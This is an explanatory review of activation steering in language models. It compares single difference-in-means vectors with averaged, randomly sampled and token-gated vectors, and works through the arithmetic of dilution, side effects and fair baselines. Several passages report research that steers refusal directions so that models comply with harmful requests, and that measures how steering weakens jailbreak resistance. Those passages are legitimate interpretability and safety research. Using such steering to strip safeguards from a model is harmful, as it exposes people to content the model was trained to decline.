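# Ensembles and Random Sampling of Steering Vectors Compared with a Single Fixed Direction

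## What steering vectors are and why a single one can fail

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations. Adding it to those activations while the model writes changes the model's behaviour. It can make the model refuse more requests, flatter less, or prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. The technique leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds almost no computation at run time, and the original behaviour returns when the vector is no longer added. Standard practice is to compute one vector per behaviour and add it on every prompt. This works on average for many behaviours, but it fails on enough individual prompts that researchers have looked for more reliable methods, including averaging several vectors, drawing vectors at random from a set, and adding a single vector at random places in the text. Testing whether any of these methods beats a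 single vector, or merely steers less, requires comparing them at equal strength with a single vector that has been carefully tuned.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each. The model updates these vectors through a stack of layers, and the running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities of the next token. Here, an activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta used in much of the reliability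 work, has 32 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Steering relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this large space. Moving an activation along the "positive sentiment" direction, for example, should make the text more cheerful. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a master's thesis from Tübingen, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that all or nearly all features are. Braun considers the strong version almost certainly false for current architectures. Steering needs only the weak version, as long as it holds for the behaviour someone wants to change.

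### Computing a vector and applying it

The usual recipe starts from contrast pairs. In one of Braun's examples the prompt offers the model 10 dollars immediately or 100 dollars a week later, with waiting as option A and the quick money as option B. The researcher makes two copies of the prompt, one ending in the answer B and the other in the answer A, runs the model on both, records the activation at the answer token in a chosen layer, and subtracts. The difference holds whatever separates the impatient answer from the patient one. It also holds the difference between the letters A and B, and other accidents of that prompt. So the researcher repeats the procedure over many prompts, shuffles which letter goes with which answer, and takes the mean:

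v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

Here a(x, y) is the activation for prompt x with answer y. A plus sign marks an answer that shows the behaviour, and a minus sign marks one that does not. The result is called a difference-in-means vector because the mean of the differences equals the difference of the two means.

The commonest way to use v is addition. At the chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation h by

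h + αv

where α is the strength. A negative α pushes away from the behaviour. The displacement is the same for every prompt, whatever h was to begin with.

Directional ablation removes something instead. It subtracts from h its own projection on v:

h − (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

The fraction measures how far h extends along v, and the subtraction removes that component entirely. Ablation has no strength setting, and the amount removed varies from token to token. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats both addition and ablation as the one-direction case of interventions on a larger subspace. It uses addition to test whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation as evidence of whether the behaviour needs that direction.

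Steering directions can also come from probes, which are small classifiers, usually linear, that predict a property from activations. A researcher labels the positive activations 1 and the negative ones 0, then fits a logistic regression to get a vector of weights w. The product w·h scores an activation h for the property. Researchers mostly use probes for monitoring, but w can also serve as a steering vector. It generally differs from v, because the difference in means depends only on the means of the two sets of activations, while the regression uses the individual activations to separate the sets. Better separation does not guarantee better steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) cites earlier work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found difference-in-means directions more causally involved in model behaviour than the directions of other probes.

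A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction. The SAE learns these features without labels, so a researcher has to search for one that matches the intended behaviour and then add its direction to the activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, reports that SAE directions have steered less well than difference-in-means vectors, though selecting features more carefully narrows the gap.

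### Scoring an intervention

For multiple-choice prompts, the effect of steering is easy to measure as the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. If steering moves this difference the wrong way, the prompt is "anti-steerable". Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, summarised each dataset with one number, steerability, which is the slope of a line fitted to the average logit difference at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5.

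A logit gap doesn't measure whether the steered model can still write a sensible paragraph. Unintended changes caused by steering are called off-target effects, and measuring them takes a wider set of tests. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a suite of 15 metrics and used it to test 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for each of three qualities: expressing the target concept, fluency, and relevance to the instruction. Standard benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), social bias and truthfulness. For each off-target metric, they recorded the drop from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts.

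Difference-in-means vectors did poorly by this measure. On the smaller model, at the strength with the best combined score, they raised concept expression by 0.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. A written prompt raised concept expression by 0.96 points and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. No activation method achieved more of the intended effect than prompting without a larger composite of side effects. Methods that learn their intervention by gradient training generally had a better trade-off than vectors computed from averages, so a plain difference-in-means vector is a fairly weak baseline for judging an ensemble. Side effects also tended to grow with strength, so in the comparisons that follow, a method that implicitly lowers the strength will usually appear to have smaller side effects for that reason alone.

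*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar loss across many behaviours. Coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, while topical relevance was 44.0 under steering and 78.6 and 82.4 under two prompting baselines. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that even vectors unrelated to safety change how often jailbreaks succeed and make models refuse more harmless requests. Some of this damage seems removable. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a learned correction to the vector reduced the safety loss while general capability scores mostly stayed within a few percentage points.

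Entanglement probably causes many of these effects. If u is a unit vector for some other behaviour, adding αv moves the activation along u by α(v·u), which is zero only when the two directions are at right angles. Yang and colleagues found some evidence of this at low strengths, where steering sometimes improved an off-target score and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. The effect of a generic disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) maps the problem more systematically, using a matrix that records how steering along one direction raises or lowers each behaviour on a fixed list of 67.

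### How often a single vector fails

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages over a dataset. Tan and colleagues looked at individual prompts, using 40 datasets and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. On several datasets, almost half the prompts were anti-steerable, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the desired answer. This was partly because models were easier to steer towards the desired answer when it had a particular label (A or B in some datasets, Yes or No in others), even though the training pairs were balanced. The preferred label varied between datasets, so no single correction would work for all of them.

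They also found that a behaviour that was hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the behaviour and its dataset account for much of the difficulty. When they changed the system or user prompt, vectors often still worked, though less well on average. Vectors transferred best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a problem because people usually use steering to get behaviour that the model does not show by itself.

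The vectors may have failed because the contrast pairs were badly written. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steering Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets. They built the training prompts from three optional ingredients: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Using at least one ingredient gives seven prompt types. For each type and dataset, they computed a vector from 250 training samples and evaluated it on 500 others, always with the same plain test format.

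All seven prompt types shifted the logits in the intended direction on average, and none clearly outperformed the rest. Depending on the prompt type, 29 to 43 percent of samples moved the wrong way. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across individual datasets, and on the six least steerable datasets some prompt types had a negative average effect. Increasing α does not fix this, because it is likely to push the anti-steerable prompts further in the wrong direction while strengthening the intended shift in the others.

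The seven vectors for a behaviour often pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of that spread comes from where the researchers recorded the activation. They recorded it at the answer token when the prompt included a filled-in answer and a step earlier when it didn't, and the model is doing a different computation at each position. The spread can't be due to too few examples, because vectors from a single prompt type hardly change once they average a few hundred samples.

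This is partly encouraging for ensembles. Vectors that differ but work about equally well are good candidates for combining, because their errors might cancel. But their performance was correlated across datasets, so where one prompt type did badly, the others tended to do badly too. Dataset averages don't show whether the vectors fail on the same individual prompts, and the case for combining them depends heavily on that.

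Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences from individual contrast pairs pointed the same way as their mean, and when positive and negative activations overlapped little along v. For behaviours without this structure, Braun's thesis lists several possible causes of failure, most of which averaging vectors would do little to fix. A constant shift may be too simple for the way the model represents the behaviour. The right direction may change with context, or the right strength may differ from prompt to prompt. The shift may also produce activations unlike any that later layers processed in training.

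Bhattarai and Alhanai's *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (September 2026) extended the geometric result from one model to six, across the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and to 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of v divided by the total variance within the positive and negative groups. Its correlation with steerability was r = 0.76, and 0.74 after they controlled for either dataset or layer.

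They then investigated why the ratio works, using artificial activations with a known true direction planted among many background features. Over 6,000 runs, the ratio tracked how closely the difference-in-means vector matched the true direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). It tracked the number of active background features only weakly (−0.33) and did not track the overlap between features. This suggests that a steering vector fails when it misses the direction it was meant to find, which would favour averaging. However, the artificial data contain exactly one true direction, so the experiment provides no evidence about behaviours that have several or none. The results on real models are correlations from multiple-choice questions, with no test of fluency. Still, the ratio takes very little compute, and a researcher can use it to spot a poor vector before steering. *Sweep Less, Steer More*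 (November 2026) tests whether similar low-compute diagnostics can shorten the search for good settings, which would also reduce the compute needed for a properly tuned single-vector baseline.

### Combining, drawing and gating

One response to these problems is to combine several vectors before use. A researcher computes v₁ to vₘ for the same behaviour from different prompts or datasets, merges them into one fixed vector, for instance by taking their mean, and adds it in the usual way. The hope is that merging cancels the incidental effects of wording and answer letter and keeps what the vectors share, so the method suits cases where each vector is a flawed estimate of one real direction.

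Random sampling keeps the vectors separate. The researcher picks one vᵢ at random for each run or each token and adds αvᵢ. This prevents a single flawed vector from affecting every output, but the researcher will sometimes pick the worst vector in the set.

Random gating uses only one vector and randomises where it is applied. At each token position, it adds αv to the activation with probability p and otherwise leaves the activation unchanged. The direction stays the same, so gating offers no obvious help with a prompt that v steers the wrong way. If it helps at all, it should be by reducing the damage caused by steering at every token.

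## How averaging, sampling and random gating change the strength of an intervention

Averaging, sampling and random gating change the strength of steering as well as its direction. Replacing one vector with the mean of five without changing α usually weakens the steering, and weaker steering tends to have smaller side effects whatever the method. Dilution means that an averaged or random intervention does only what a weaker fixed vector would do. Simple arithmetic shows how much each operation should weaken the steering and when it could do more than dilute it.

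### Averaging vectors

Take m steering vectors, each scaled to length 1, and suppose that every pair has the same cosine similarity c. The squared length of their mean is the sum of all m² dot products, divided by m². Of these products, m pair a vector with itself and equal 1, and the other m(m − 1) equal c. The length is therefore

‖v̄‖ = √((1 + (m − 1)c) / m)

For five vectors with c = 0.3, v̄ is 0.66 times as long as one of the original vectors, so adding αv̄ at the old α moves the activation about a third less. With more vectors, this ratio falls towards √c, or 0.55. A cosine of 0.3 is realistic for vectors built from different prompts. Braun found cosines of 0.32 to 0.44 between vectors from prompts without a filled-in answer, and 0.25 to 0.86 between vectors from prompts with one.

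Whether the missing third matters depends on what it contained. Suppose that each vector mixes a shared direction s, which produces the behaviour, with noise of its own:

vᵢ = √c s + √(1 − c) nᵢ

Here each nᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to s and to the other noise vectors, which is nearly true of independent random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. With c = 0.3, a single vector has a cosine of 0.55 with s and carries noise of length 0.84. In the mean of five vectors, the signal part is still 0.55 because all five share it, while the noise partly cancels, leaving a length of √(0.7/5) = 0.37. The mean therefore has length 0.66, and its cosine with s is 0.55/0.66 = 0.83.

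Without rescaling, the average pushes as far along s as a single vector, with less than half the noise. Rescaled to length 1, it pushes about one and a half times as far. Averaging does not dilute the intervention in either case, because a single vector scaled down to length 0.66 would push only 0.36 along s.

This result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the vectors also share an artefact, such as a pull towards the answer "A", which makes up a third of the squared length of their common component, while the behaviour makes up the other two thirds. The mean of five vectors then has a cosine of 0.67 with the behaviour's direction, up from 0.45 for one vector. Adding more vectors cannot raise it above 0.82, because averaging does not remove the shared artefact.

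An ordinary difference-in-means vector is already an average over contrast pairs, so it shrinks in the same way. Braun found that the mean length of the individual differences was around 2 times the length of the final vector for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 times for the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, the formula implies a typical cosine between two differences of about 0.25 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.06 for the least steerable. An unscaled vector for a poorly steerable behaviour is short relative to its training differences, so a low dose may explain some of its weak average effect at a fixed α, but it can't explain why some prompts move the wrong way.

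### Sampling vectors

Now suppose the researcher draws the vector at random from the set. Write the draw as v = μ + ε, where μ is the mean of the set and ε is a deviation that averages to zero. Let f be any outcome that depends smoothly on the activation, either a benefit or a harm. A second-order Taylor expansion around h + αμ gives

f(h + αv) ≈ f(h + αμ) + α ∇f·ε + (α²/2) εᵀHε

where ∇f is the gradient of f and H is its matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. The middle term vanishes on average, which leaves

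E[f(h + αv)] ≈ f(h + αμ) + (α²/2) tr(HΣ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, which describes how much they differ and in which directions. The trace, tr, sums curvature times spread over all directions. To first order, sampling therefore has the same expected effect as steering with the unscaled mean, which had length 0.66 in the example.

However, sampling keeps the noise that averaging removes. Each of the five vectors has a squared length of 1 and their mean has a squared length of 0.44, so 56 percent of the mean squared displacement under sampling comes from deviations that cancel out across draws. If harm is proportional to squared displacement, sampling causes about 2.3 times as much harm as the mean vector for the same first-order benefit. Sampling could make up for this only if the benefit curved upwards in the directions in which the vectors differ.

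The size of the penalty depends strongly on which directions those are. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated the curvature of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector, for four behaviours at three layers in each of three models. The loss was low when the model gave high probability to a first word typical of the behaviour, such as the "I" that begins "I can't help with that". The curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times as large along the most curved direction as along the least curved. On Llama 3.1 8B, a component with only 2.6 percent of the vector's squared length produced nearly all of the change in next-token probabilities during generation. Sampling from a widely spread set of vectors could therefore incur a smaller penalty than sampling from a tightly clustered set, if the widely spread vectors differ less along those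 few sharply curved directions.

The effect of sampling also depends on how often the researcher draws a vector. With a new draw at every token, the deviations from μ largely cancel within a single text, so each text receives close to μ on average. Averaged over 100 tokens, the deviation is typically a tenth as long as that of a single draw. With one draw per run, the same deviation applies to every token and cancels only across runs.

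Suppose one vector in a set of five reverses the behaviour. Drawing a vector once per run would reverse the behaviour in about a fifth of the texts. Drawing one at every token would push each text the wrong way at about a fifth of its positions, but the other four fifths would usually outweigh that. Drawing once per run therefore suits someone who will read many runs and wants them to vary. Drawing at every token is better for consistent behaviour, but the mean vector should have much the same effect with less displacement.

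### Gating tokens

Gating a vector of length 1 with probability p gives a mean dose of pα, the same as a constant vector of strength pα. The mean squared displacement is pα² under gating and p²α² under the constant vector, so gating makes it 1/p times as large. (Dropout, which switches off random units during training, adds variance in a similar way, and this acts as a penalty on the network's weights.)

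Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues tested this kind of gating with SAE directions in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026). They tuned α once with every token steered, then held it fixed as they lowered p. The mean dose therefore fell along with the share of steered tokens, so their results mix the effects of gating and weaker steering.

To compare gating with the weaker constant vector, let B(x) be the benefit of steering one token at strength x, with B(0) = 0, and suppose for now that tokens do not affect one another. Gating at strength α with probability p gives an average benefit of pB(α), while a constant vector at strength pα gives B(pα). By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. Gating therefore does at least as well as the constant vector if B is convex, meaning that each extra unit of strength adds more benefit than the last.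 If B is concave, with diminishing returns, gating does no better and usually does worse. The reverse holds for harm, since less is better, so gating has an advantage only where harm is concave.

The table compares steering half the tokens at strength 2 with steering every token at strength 1. The mean dose is 1 in both cases.

| Response to strength x | Half the tokens at strength 2 | All tokens at strength 1 |
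|---|---|---|
| Benefit proportional to strength: x | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Benefit with a threshold: 1 from x = 1.5 upwards, 0 below | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Benefit that saturates: 1 − e^(−x) | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Harm that accelerates: x² | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm that levels off: x²/(1 + x²) | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the benefit is proportional to the vector's strength, random gating reduces the average benefit by as much as scaling the vector down to the same average strength. If the harm grows faster than the strength does, gating is worse than the weaker vector because it causes more harm on average for the same benefit.

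Measured responses combine several of these shapes. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as α grows in a simplified language model, and they found mostly S-shaped curves in real models. An S-curve is convex at first and concave later, so gating scores higher than a constant vector of strength pα only where the straight line between the curve's points at 0 and α lies above the curve. For a logistic curve with its midpoint at strength 2, a steepness of 3 and α set to 4, gating scores higher at low p and the constant vector scores higher at high p. Steering a quarter of the tokens gives a score of 0.25, against 0.05 for a constant vector of strength 1, while steering three quarters of them gives 0.75, against 0.95 for a constant vector of strength 3.

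The evidence on harm is less favourable to gating. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that the model's prediction error on ordinary text grows with the square of α near zero, so it is convex there. The error levels off only at very large strengths, where the prompt barely affects the output, so gating has an advantage on harm mainly once the steered tokens no longer make sense. Eshraghi and colleagues tuned α with every token steered and found that the intended effect saturated, while perplexity (how improbable the text is under another language model) was stable at first and then rose sharply. If tokens were independent, a saturating benefit and an accelerating harm would both favour the weaker constant vector.

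The best theoretical argument for gating is that steering may have little effect below a threshold strength, and there is some evidence for this. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes experiments that moved an activation gradually from one prompt's value to another's. The output barely changed over some stretches and then changed sharply at a boundary, and these boundaries were sharper in larger models and after more training. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that the resistance to small changes depends on their direction. A constant vector of strength pα might therefore stay inside a stable region at every token and have no effect, while a gated vector of strength α pushes some tokens over a boundary. However, the same stability would also protect the text from harm by the weaker vector, and crossing a boundary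 could cause side effects along with the intended change.

### Combining scores with correlated errors

The formula for the length of an average has a counterpart for scores. Suppose that m probes or steering vectors each give a score with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two is ρ. The variance of the average score is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/m

Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. With ρ = 0.8, five members reduce the variance by 16 percent, and the reduction can't exceed 20 percent however many are added. With ρ = 0.3, five members reduce it by 56 percent and twenty by about 67 percent, close to the limit of 70 percent.

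The formula applies directly to probes, whose scores a researcher can average. It also applies approximately to steering, because to first order the effect of an averaged vector on a prompt is the average of the individual vectors' effects. This gives a rough estimate of how much averaging could reduce the number of anti-steerable prompts. If each vector's effect is normally distributed across prompts with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, a single vector moves 31 percent of prompts the wrong way, which is within the range that Braun and colleagues measured. Averaging five vectors lowers this to 13 percent if their effects are uncorrelated, 23 percent if ρ = 0.3, and 29 percent if ρ = 0.8.

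Vectors built from different prompt types tend to do badly on the same datasets, but Braun found much more mixed correlations between their effects on individual prompts. One vector, built from prompts with worked examples, had a negative rank correlation with many of the others. Averaging can help when vectors fail on different prompts, because they can compensate for one another, but it only makes the failure more consistent when all of them push a prompt the wrong way.

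### What transformers do differently

Tokens are clearly not independent. Eshraghi and colleagues steered half the tokens on Llama 3.1 8B and kept over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. If tokens were independent, they would have kept exactly half. The effect is larger partly because attention carries the steered activations to later positions, and because each word the model writes under steering stays in the context for the rest of the text. According to *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), activation steering can amplify across layers and over time, which makes it sensitive to its settings. A text-level score such as toxicity can also saturate before every token has been steered.

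*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple model of this carry-over. Let sₜ be how well the activation at token t aligns with the intended behaviour, and let mₜ be 1 if that token is steered and 0 otherwise. The model assumes that

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + (1 − φ)β₀ + gmₜ + noise

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of alignment that carries over to the next token, β₀ is the level without steering, and g is the effect of steering one token. The long-run average alignment is then β₀ + gp/(1 − φ). If g is proportional to α, this average depends only on the mean dose pα, and gating has the same average effect as the weaker constant vector.

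Gating still makes the alignment fluctuate. Relative to the average shift, the standard deviation of the fluctuation is √((1 − p)/p) × √((1 − φ)/(1 + φ)). At p = 0.5, the fluctuation is as large as the shift itself when nothing carries over (φ = 0), but only 23 percent of it when φ = 0.9. Strong carry-over smooths out the random gaps, so gating comes to resemble a weaker constant vector, at least for behaviours that build up over a text. The two could still differ if a threshold acts on each activation separately, before any smoothing. The equation is a linear approximation that the paper uses to study the stability of its own method, so it is only a guide to what might happen.

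The effect of a fixed α also varies with the length of the activation, because transformer layers rescale their inputs. Adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 produces a cosine of 0.45 with the steering direction. If the activation has length 20, the cosine is only 0.24. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that activation lengths varied much more in Gemma than in most layers of Llama and Qwen models. Across seven models, linear probes could identify concepts almost as well from an activation's direction alone as from the full activation, while its length alone was nearly useless. Length still affected text quality. At high strengths, allowing a slight increase in activation length lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 with little change in the intended effect.

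Some steering software adjusts the activation after adding the vector, which makes the actual dose differ from pα. *A Coin Flip Per Token* restored each steered activation to its original length and limited how far it could extend along v. The paper used α of 2 to 2.5 on Llama 3.1 8B and 30 to 35 on Gemma 2 2B, so strengths are not comparable between models. At large strengths, the second-order expansion for sampling may be inaccurate because it describes only small deviations.

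### Comparisons for a fair test

A test of averaging should include the mean vector at its original length, to show whether removing noise reduces side effects, and rescaled to the length of the single vector, to show whether better alignment strengthens the intended effect. If a gate applies a vector of strength α with probability p, a constant vector can match either its mean dose, with strength pα, or its mean squared displacement, with strength √p × α. With α = 4 and p = 0.25, these strengths are 1 and 2, so a gated method could easily do better than one of these constant vectors and worse than the other.

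Two vectors of equal norm can still disturb a model by different amounts, because the model may be much more sensitive to one direction than to the other. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matched vectors by how much they changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral prompts. It measured this change as KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and adjusted each vector's strength until the divergence fell between 0.09 and 0.11. It did this without using the behaviour scores, so the adjustment could not favour any vector.

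The direct test for dilution is to compare methods at equal mean dose. Gating with probability p at strength α should be compared with steering every token at strength pα. *A Coin Flip Per Token* did not include this baseline and compared gating only with no steering, full steering and a written prompt. Sampling from a set of vectors should be compared with steering by the set's unscaled mean. Researchers also need to count the tokens actually steered. When Eshraghi and colleagues drew one gate for the first 64 positions of each sequence, setting p to 0.5 steered only 26 percent of the tokens. In *Right Token, Right Time*, they held the strength and the share of steered tokens equal across gating methods. This isolates the effect of which tokens are steered, but it can't show whether gating is better than steering every token more weakly.

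In practice, it is often most useful to compare methods at equal intended effect, adjusting each one until it changes the behaviour by the same amount and then comparing fluency, capability and safety. Aparin and Gaintseva used a version of this for six ways of applying a single direction. They searched for the strength at which each method reached the same average cosine with that direction, then compared perplexity and accuracy on a knowledge benchmark. An ensemble test should instead match behaviour in the finished text, since two interventions with the same internal score can affect the text differently.

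An ensemble should be compared with a tuned single vector, because it can look good beside a badly chosen one. The single vector should get the same search over layers and strengths as the ensemble, using prompts that are not in the final test. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first ruling out strengths at which the output degenerates, then choosing the remaining strength that best expresses the concept within a fixed limit on lost quality. If the ensemble's members vary in quality, the comparison should also include the member that does best on the tuning prompts.

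Steering with random directions helps measure how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five random vectors as this control, matched in length to the steering vector and held fixed across prompts. Holding them fixed matters because random vectors redrawn at every token would largely cancel out. Luo and colleagues used 320 random directions to test a vector against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, in Qwen3-14B. The random directions were almost perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, yet at matched KL divergence they produced 26.5 percent of its effect on average.

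A control can also resemble the real vector more than a researcher expects. Luo and colleagues built a second set of 320 controls from the original contrast pairs by randomly reversing which side of each pair counted as positive. A quarter of these controls had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with it.

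The same experiment suggests that better alignment may increase the effect less than the arithmetic of averaging implies. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 percent of its effect, those at about 0.5 had 85 percent, and those at about 0.9 had 97 percent. If a similar curve held for alignment with a behaviour's true direction, averaging five vectors to raise the cosine from 0.55 to 0.83 would raise the effect only from about 87 to about 95 percent of the maximum. The curve comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and it pools several kinds of control vector, so better alignment may matter more for other behaviours.

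## Averaging many examples into one vector, and removing what averaging leaves

An ordinary difference-in-means vector is already a simple ensemble, since it averages the differences from hundreds of contrast pairs. The practice dates from 2023, when Alexander Turner and colleagues steered models with the difference between a single pair of prompts, and Nina Rimsky and colleagues then averaged such differences over many pairs. An ensemble of steering vectors averages a second time, so its value depends on which errors remain after the first average.

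### How quickly an average settles

Suppose that the differences from individual contrast pairs are equally long, and that any two of them have the same cosine similarity c. The cosine between the average of n differences and the average of an unlimited number is then

√(nc / (1 + (n − 1)c))

Braun's measurements imply a c of about 0.25 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.06 for the least steerable. With c = 0.25, the average of ten examples has a cosine of 0.88 with the final direction, and the average of a hundred has 0.985. With c = 0.06, the cosine is 0.62 for ten examples, 0.93 for a hundred and 0.97 for 250. This fits Braun's finding that a vector hardly changes once it averages a few hundred samples. Braun also found that vectors converge faster on more steerable datasets. This may be because a low c, which slows convergence in the formula, also means that the examples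 have little direction in common.

Averaging more examples from the same source only brings the vector closer to that source's mean. If the mean points partly in the wrong direction, the vector will too, however stable it looks.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (which also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*), tested whether more examples improve the steering itself. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, ranging from double spacing to impersonating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply for the target trait, coherence and relevance. They varied the number of examples behind each vector and tried strengths from 1 to 10. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths. With more data, trait expression kept rising to higher strengths, and the text became incoherent only at higher strengths too. Bas and Novak concluded that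 about 10 examples are enough to find the direction, while 100 or more reduce the noise enough to allow stronger steering. They plotted this result only for a "Vegan" persona, so the two numbers are at best a rule of thumb.

Part of the result may come from vector length. An average gets shorter as more examples are added, and Bas and Novak found that the raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the dataset grew. They do not describe rescaling the vectors to a common length. If c is 0.06, the average of 100 differences is about a third shorter than the average of 10, so a strength of 6 with the larger dataset moves an activation about as far as a strength of 4 with the smaller one. The larger dataset would then appear to allow stronger steering even with no other advantage. However, a shorter vector would shift the curve to higher strengths without raising its peak.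 Bas and Novak also report better steering quality with more data, so less noise probably accounts for some of the improvement.

### Different samples and different sources

Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, avoided the problem of length by scaling every vector to length 1. They steered refusal in Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is built on the same Llama base. They computed one vector for each of seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 helpful replies. They also drew ten random sets of the same size from the pooled datasets. These "random draws" are samples of real examples, not random directions, so they show how much a vector depends on which examples were sampled.

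Their steerability score runs from 0 to 1. A prompt counts as steered if at least one tested strength makes the model coherently comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The score averages the share of harmful prompts steered to compliance and the share of harmless prompts steered to refusal, leaving out prompts on which the model already behaved that way. The table also gives the share of prompts on which the text degenerated before any strength worked. The averages over the seven datasets are calculated from the individual results.

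| Vector | Tülu: steerability | Tülu: lost to degeneration | Llama: steerability | Llama: lost to degeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random draws from the pool, mean | 0.966 | 0.029 | 0.943 | 0.039 |
| Ten random draws, lowest to highest | 0.949–0.981 | 0.016–0.043 | 0.929–0.965 | 0.026–0.051 |
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 0.022 | 0.950 | 0.032 |
| Seven single datasets, mean | 0.919 | 0.065 | 0.860 | 0.088 |
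| Best single dataset | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.960 | 0.028 |
| Worst single dataset | 0.730 | 0.216 | 0.667 | 0.181 |

The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of examples within it. On Tülu, steerability varied by 0.03 between random draws and by 0.26 between datasets. Within a dataset, a vector from a random third of the examples typically had a cosine of 0.99 with the vector from all of them, an angle of about 7 degrees. Vectors from different datasets had an average cosine of about 0.76, an angle of about 40 degrees.

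This is also one of the cleaner tests of averaging across sources, because the pooled draws and the single-dataset vectors used the same number of examples and the same strengths. Mixing sources gave a better vector than the average single source did, and less than half as much text degenerated. But the best single dataset beat the whole pool on both models. Averaging therefore protects against choosing a bad source when the sources can't be tested first, but it may add nothing when they can.

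The steerability score is limited here because each prompt can use whichever strength works, and many vectors score close to the maximum. Results at a fixed strength are similar. On one set of harmful requests, where unsteered Tülu complied 3 percent of the time, the pooled vector raised compliance to 79 percent at a moderate strength. Vectors from single datasets raised it to between 30 and 80 percent. In each case, at most 3 percent of replies degenerated.

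*Genesis Steering* mainly proposes building vectors from a model's own fine-tuning data. The three datasets from Tülu's fine-tuning mixture steered Tülu better on average than the other four. But their advantage was even larger on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not known to have trained on them, so they may simply be better datasets. Bodin and colleagues also tried to identify likely training examples with membership scores, which estimate whether a model saw a given text in training. On Tülu, vectors from the top-ranked examples scored only 0.009 to 0.014 higher than vectors from randomly drawn examples. For the selection with the largest gain, the 95 percent interval ran from −0.001 to 0.029.

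### Errors that every example shares

Averaging contrast pairs has the same limit as averaging whole vectors. It reduces independent noise but doesn't remove an artefact that the pairs share. Using a hundred times as many pairs cuts only the noise, to a tenth. If every pair pushes slightly towards longer replies, for example, the final vector will too.

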